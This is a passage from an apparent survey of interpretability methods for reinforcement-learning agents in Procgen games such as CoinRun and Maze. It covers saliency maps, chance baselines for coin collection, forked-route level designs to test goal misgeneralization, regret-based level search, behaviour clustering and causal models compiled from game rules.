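Langosco and colleagues computed gradient saliency maps to find out what their agent's value estimate depended on. In these maps, the end wall was at least as bright as the coin. But the signs of the scores were hard to interpret, and saws sometimes seemed to raise the value estimate, so the researchers used only the size of the scores. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, but the coin might matter too. Their comparison of images with and without a coin, which needs no saliency map, gave a clearer answer.

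Members of the research group also applied the 2020 team's factorization to levels with moved coins and no longer found a single coin group. Several groups now had coins among their strongest examples, sometimes mixed with saws or coloured ground. The main contributor to the 2020 study objected that they had used the altered levels both to choose the groups and to measure the attributions, which could hide a weakened coin group. He also warned against relying on a group's strongest examples, because coins may appear in most of them even if the group gives coins only a small weight.

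As a remedy, he suggested choosing the groups on ordinary levels and then measuring those same groups on the altered ones. The coin group's attribution could fall for two reasons. Suppose its activation is normally 3 and the average slope of the value estimate is 1, which gives an attribution of 3. With the coin moved, the attribution might fall to 1 because the activation drops to 1, or because the activation stays at 3 and the slope drops to ⅓. In the first case, the early layers fail to detect a coin in an unfamiliar place. In the second, they detect it but the later layers use it less. He expected a mixture of both.

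### The trouble with random coins

Moving the coin to a random place is a weaker test than it seems, because an agent can pick up a coin by accident. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) measured how often this happens. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 altered levels. A policy that ignored the screen and chose at random between running right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%.

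With so many levels, chance can't explain the difference of 3.6 percentage points, but the difference need not have anything to do with coins. Armstrong and colleagues think it plausible that the trained agent survived longer because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava. They also used a person's choice between two candidate goals to retrain an agent to go after the coin, and it got the coin in 71.70% of levels. That is only about 16 percentage points more than a blind policy achieved.

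As a fairer baseline, Langosco and colleagues estimated how often an agent with the same skills would run into a coin it couldn't see. Even their agents trained only with coins at the end missed the coin less often than this baseline, so the coin probably had some effect on them, although they mostly ran past it.

### Designing levels for one claim

A CoinRun agent that reaches the coin may be going to the coin, going right, or going to the end wall. A level helps tell these explanations apart only if they predict different behaviour.

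| Level | If it goes to the coin | If it goes right | If it goes to the end wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin beside the end wall | Gets the coin | Gets the coin | Gets the coin |
| Coin on a side ledge halfway along | Climbs to the ledge | Runs past | Runs past |
| Coin on the ledge, and an end wall the player can pass through | Climbs to the ledge | Runs through the wall | Stops at the wall |
| Start in the middle, coin to the left | Goes left | Goes right | Goes right |

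The ledge should be off the normal route, so that the agent rarely lands on it by accident. The agent must also be able to climb it, or a failure to get the coin would show only a lack of skill. Researchers can check this with a version of the level where the agent has to cross the ledge to reach the end.

An even cleaner design uses a fork. Build levels in which an upper and a lower route both lead to the end, and run each level twice, once with the coin on the upper route and once with it on the lower. The effect of the coin is

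(share of upper routes with the coin above) − (share of upper routes with the coin below)

Suppose an agent takes the upper route in 70% of levels with the coin above and in 68% with the coin below. The coin's position makes a difference of only 2 percentage points, and the agent just prefers the upper route. An experimenter who tested only the levels with the coin above might report that the agent goes to the coin 70% of the time. Each layout appears with the coin in both positions, so anything else about the layout that favours one route cancels out when the two percentages are compared.

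Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% with reasonable reliability takes about 1,600 levels for each position of the coin, or fewer if pairing the levels removes much of the variation. At 200 steps per level and 2,000 steps per second, running all 3,200 levels would take about five minutes.

A third run could put a different object in the coin's place. If the agent turns towards a crate as readily as towards a coin, it responds to any object on the route. Swapping objects can also show which property of an object matters. Langosco and colleagues trained a Maze agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour affected its choice more than shape did.

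Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, ran this kind of test on a much larger scale and found the opposite tendency, with shape generally mattering more than colour. They trained 108 maze agents to reach objects with a particular colour and shape, some of them to reach two such objects in succession. They then offered each agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes per pair. Their images had twice as many pixels in each direction as Procgen's, which may have made shapes easier to recognise. Langosco and colleagues' result also rests on one choice of objects.

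Brown and Young also found that they could summarise an agent's choices by giving each object a score s, with

probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B)))

In 89.7% of the remaining pairs, scores fitted to some of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Training did not require this consistency, because the agents had mostly learned to reach one object at a time. A single test with two objects therefore gives some indication of how the agent will choose between others, but the scores do not explain how the network makes those choices.

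Whether an agent goes to an object may also depend on where the object is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues made 122 levels with the same walls and starting square but the cheese in a different place, then coloured each square of the maze by the return the agent earned with the cheese there. Some agents succeeded only when the cheese was in certain parts of the maze. If such an agent were tested with only one cheese position, researchers could conclude either that it goes to the cheese or that it doesn't, depending on the position they chose.

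### From levels to a test of attribution

Researchers can use procedurally generated levels to check an attribution method without having to judge its maps. They can train one agent with the coin always at the end of the level and another with the coin often in random places, then use levels with forked routes to measure how much the coin affects each agent's choice. When they apply the attribution method to the frame just before the fork, it should attribute a substantial share of the decision to the coin for the agent whose route depends on it, and almost none for the other. If the method highlights the coin equally for both agents, it is responding to the image rather than to how each agent decides.

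This requires someone to have thought of the rival explanation. The training method that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested could help find rivals that nobody has thought of. It searches for levels with high regret, defined as

regret = best possible return on the level − the agent's return

If the agent runs past coins, levels with moved coins have high regret and the search keeps them. In most of the experiments, training on such levels prevented goal misgeneralization where ordinary training did not. A researcher could run the same search on a trained agent and look for what the highest-regret levels have in common. Some of those levels will just be difficult, so the researcher would then check whether the agent failed or competently did something else.

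The search also depends on a good estimate of the best possible return. In a game with keys and chests, one version used the best return seen so far on each level. Good returns were rare on the distinguishing levels, so it underestimated their regret and did worse than ordinary training. The search also can't find levels that its generator never makes. One version began without any distinguishing levels and succeeded only because it could create them by editing other levels.

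### Grouping frames by what is happening

Procgen's variety also helps with explaining whole stretches of play. Researchers had earlier plotted a deep Q-network's activations on many Atari frames as points on a map, placing frames with similar activations close together. Frames of similar situations formed clusters. But an Atari game repeats nearly the same scenes, so two frames of the same situation usually also have nearly the same pixels, and the clusters could reflect either the similar situations or the similar pixels.

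*Enhancing Interpretability in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Semantic Clustering* (Zhang, Lieffers and Pyarelal, NeurIPS 2025) uses Procgen because two levels can look quite different while the player is doing the same thing in both. The paper reports clusters that correspond to behaviours such as making small jumps or touching a mushroom, and that persist over successive frames. Since the scenery varies, the clusters are less likely to result from similar pixels.

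A cluster of small jumps shows that the network treats those moments alike, but it doesn't show what led to the jumps. One could test whether the nearest obstacle matters by removing it from each frame in the cluster. If most of the frames then move to another cluster, the obstacle is part of what they have in common.

### Known answers about the game

The rules of a game are known exactly, which is rare in other applications of machine learning. *Compiling VGDL into Causal Models* (Jiwatode, Rosenhahn and Dockhorn, 2026) proposes automatically turning those rules into a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each variable from its direct causes. The games are written in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL), which specifies a game's objects, what happens when they touch, and how the game ends.

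Their example has a player, walls, a goal and an enemy that moves at random. Touching the goal removes it, and the player wins when no goals are left. In simplified form, two of the equations are

goal present next = goal present now, and player not touching it

game won = no goals present

The starting layout, the enemy's random moves and the player's actions come from outside the equations. An experimenter can keep the layout and random moves the same, change one action and calculate exactly how the game would have gone. The equations also show that the enemy can affect the goal only through the player. An experimenter could use them to check whether moving an object also changes something else that matters to the hypothesis, which is the "fat-hand" problem from the Atari experiments.

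But the causal model takes the player's action as an outside input, so it can't explain why an agent chose that action. Explaining the choice would require adding the agent's network as another equation, with the picture as its input and the action as its output. This equation is hard to explain, which is why decisions need to be traced. The causal model can correctly answer questions about outcomes, such as whether a jump at step 40 was necessary to win.

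Jiwatode and colleagues have not yet tried the models on an agent. The number of equations grows with the length of a game's description, complicated physics may need approximations, and any bug in the actual game makes the model wrong. Procgen's games are written as ordinary program code and have no such description, so someone would have to write one or extract the equations from the code, which the researchers leave to future work.

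### What these games leave out

CoinRun has few kinds of object and few pictures of each. A network can recognise a coin from a small arrangement of yellowish pixels, and the 2020 agent once mistook a yellow-brown patch of background for one. The team tried to make the network learn more about appearance by generating the artwork at random and adding noise to the pictures. Neither change helped them generate images that show what a channel responds to. They suspected that an agent can still win the game with simple visual shortcuts. A method that finds coin detectors in CoinRun may therefore fail where objects vary in size, lighting and angle.

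The games also have simple rules, and Cobbe and colleagues designed them to need little memory. It is therefore reasonable to explain an action from a single frame, which would often be wrong for an agent that has to remember earlier frames.

Researchers prefer small networks because they are easier to analyze, but Cobbe and colleagues found that larger networks learned faster and generalized better, while the smallest they tried hardly learned at all. The compact network in *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target?* mastered Heist only when trained on unlimited levels, whereas the full-sized design can learn the game from a limited set. The compact network's detectors may differ from those of the larger networks people normally use.

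An agent's behaviour in a specially built level may be a reaction to something unfamiliar. A CoinRun agent, for example, has never started in the middle of a level or met a wall it can run through. To reduce this risk, an experimenter can check that the agent still avoids saws and completes the level, and can make the smallest change that distinguishes between the competing explanations. Adding such levels to the training would make them familiar, but it might also change the agent's goal, as it did in CoinRun when they made up just 2% of the training levels.
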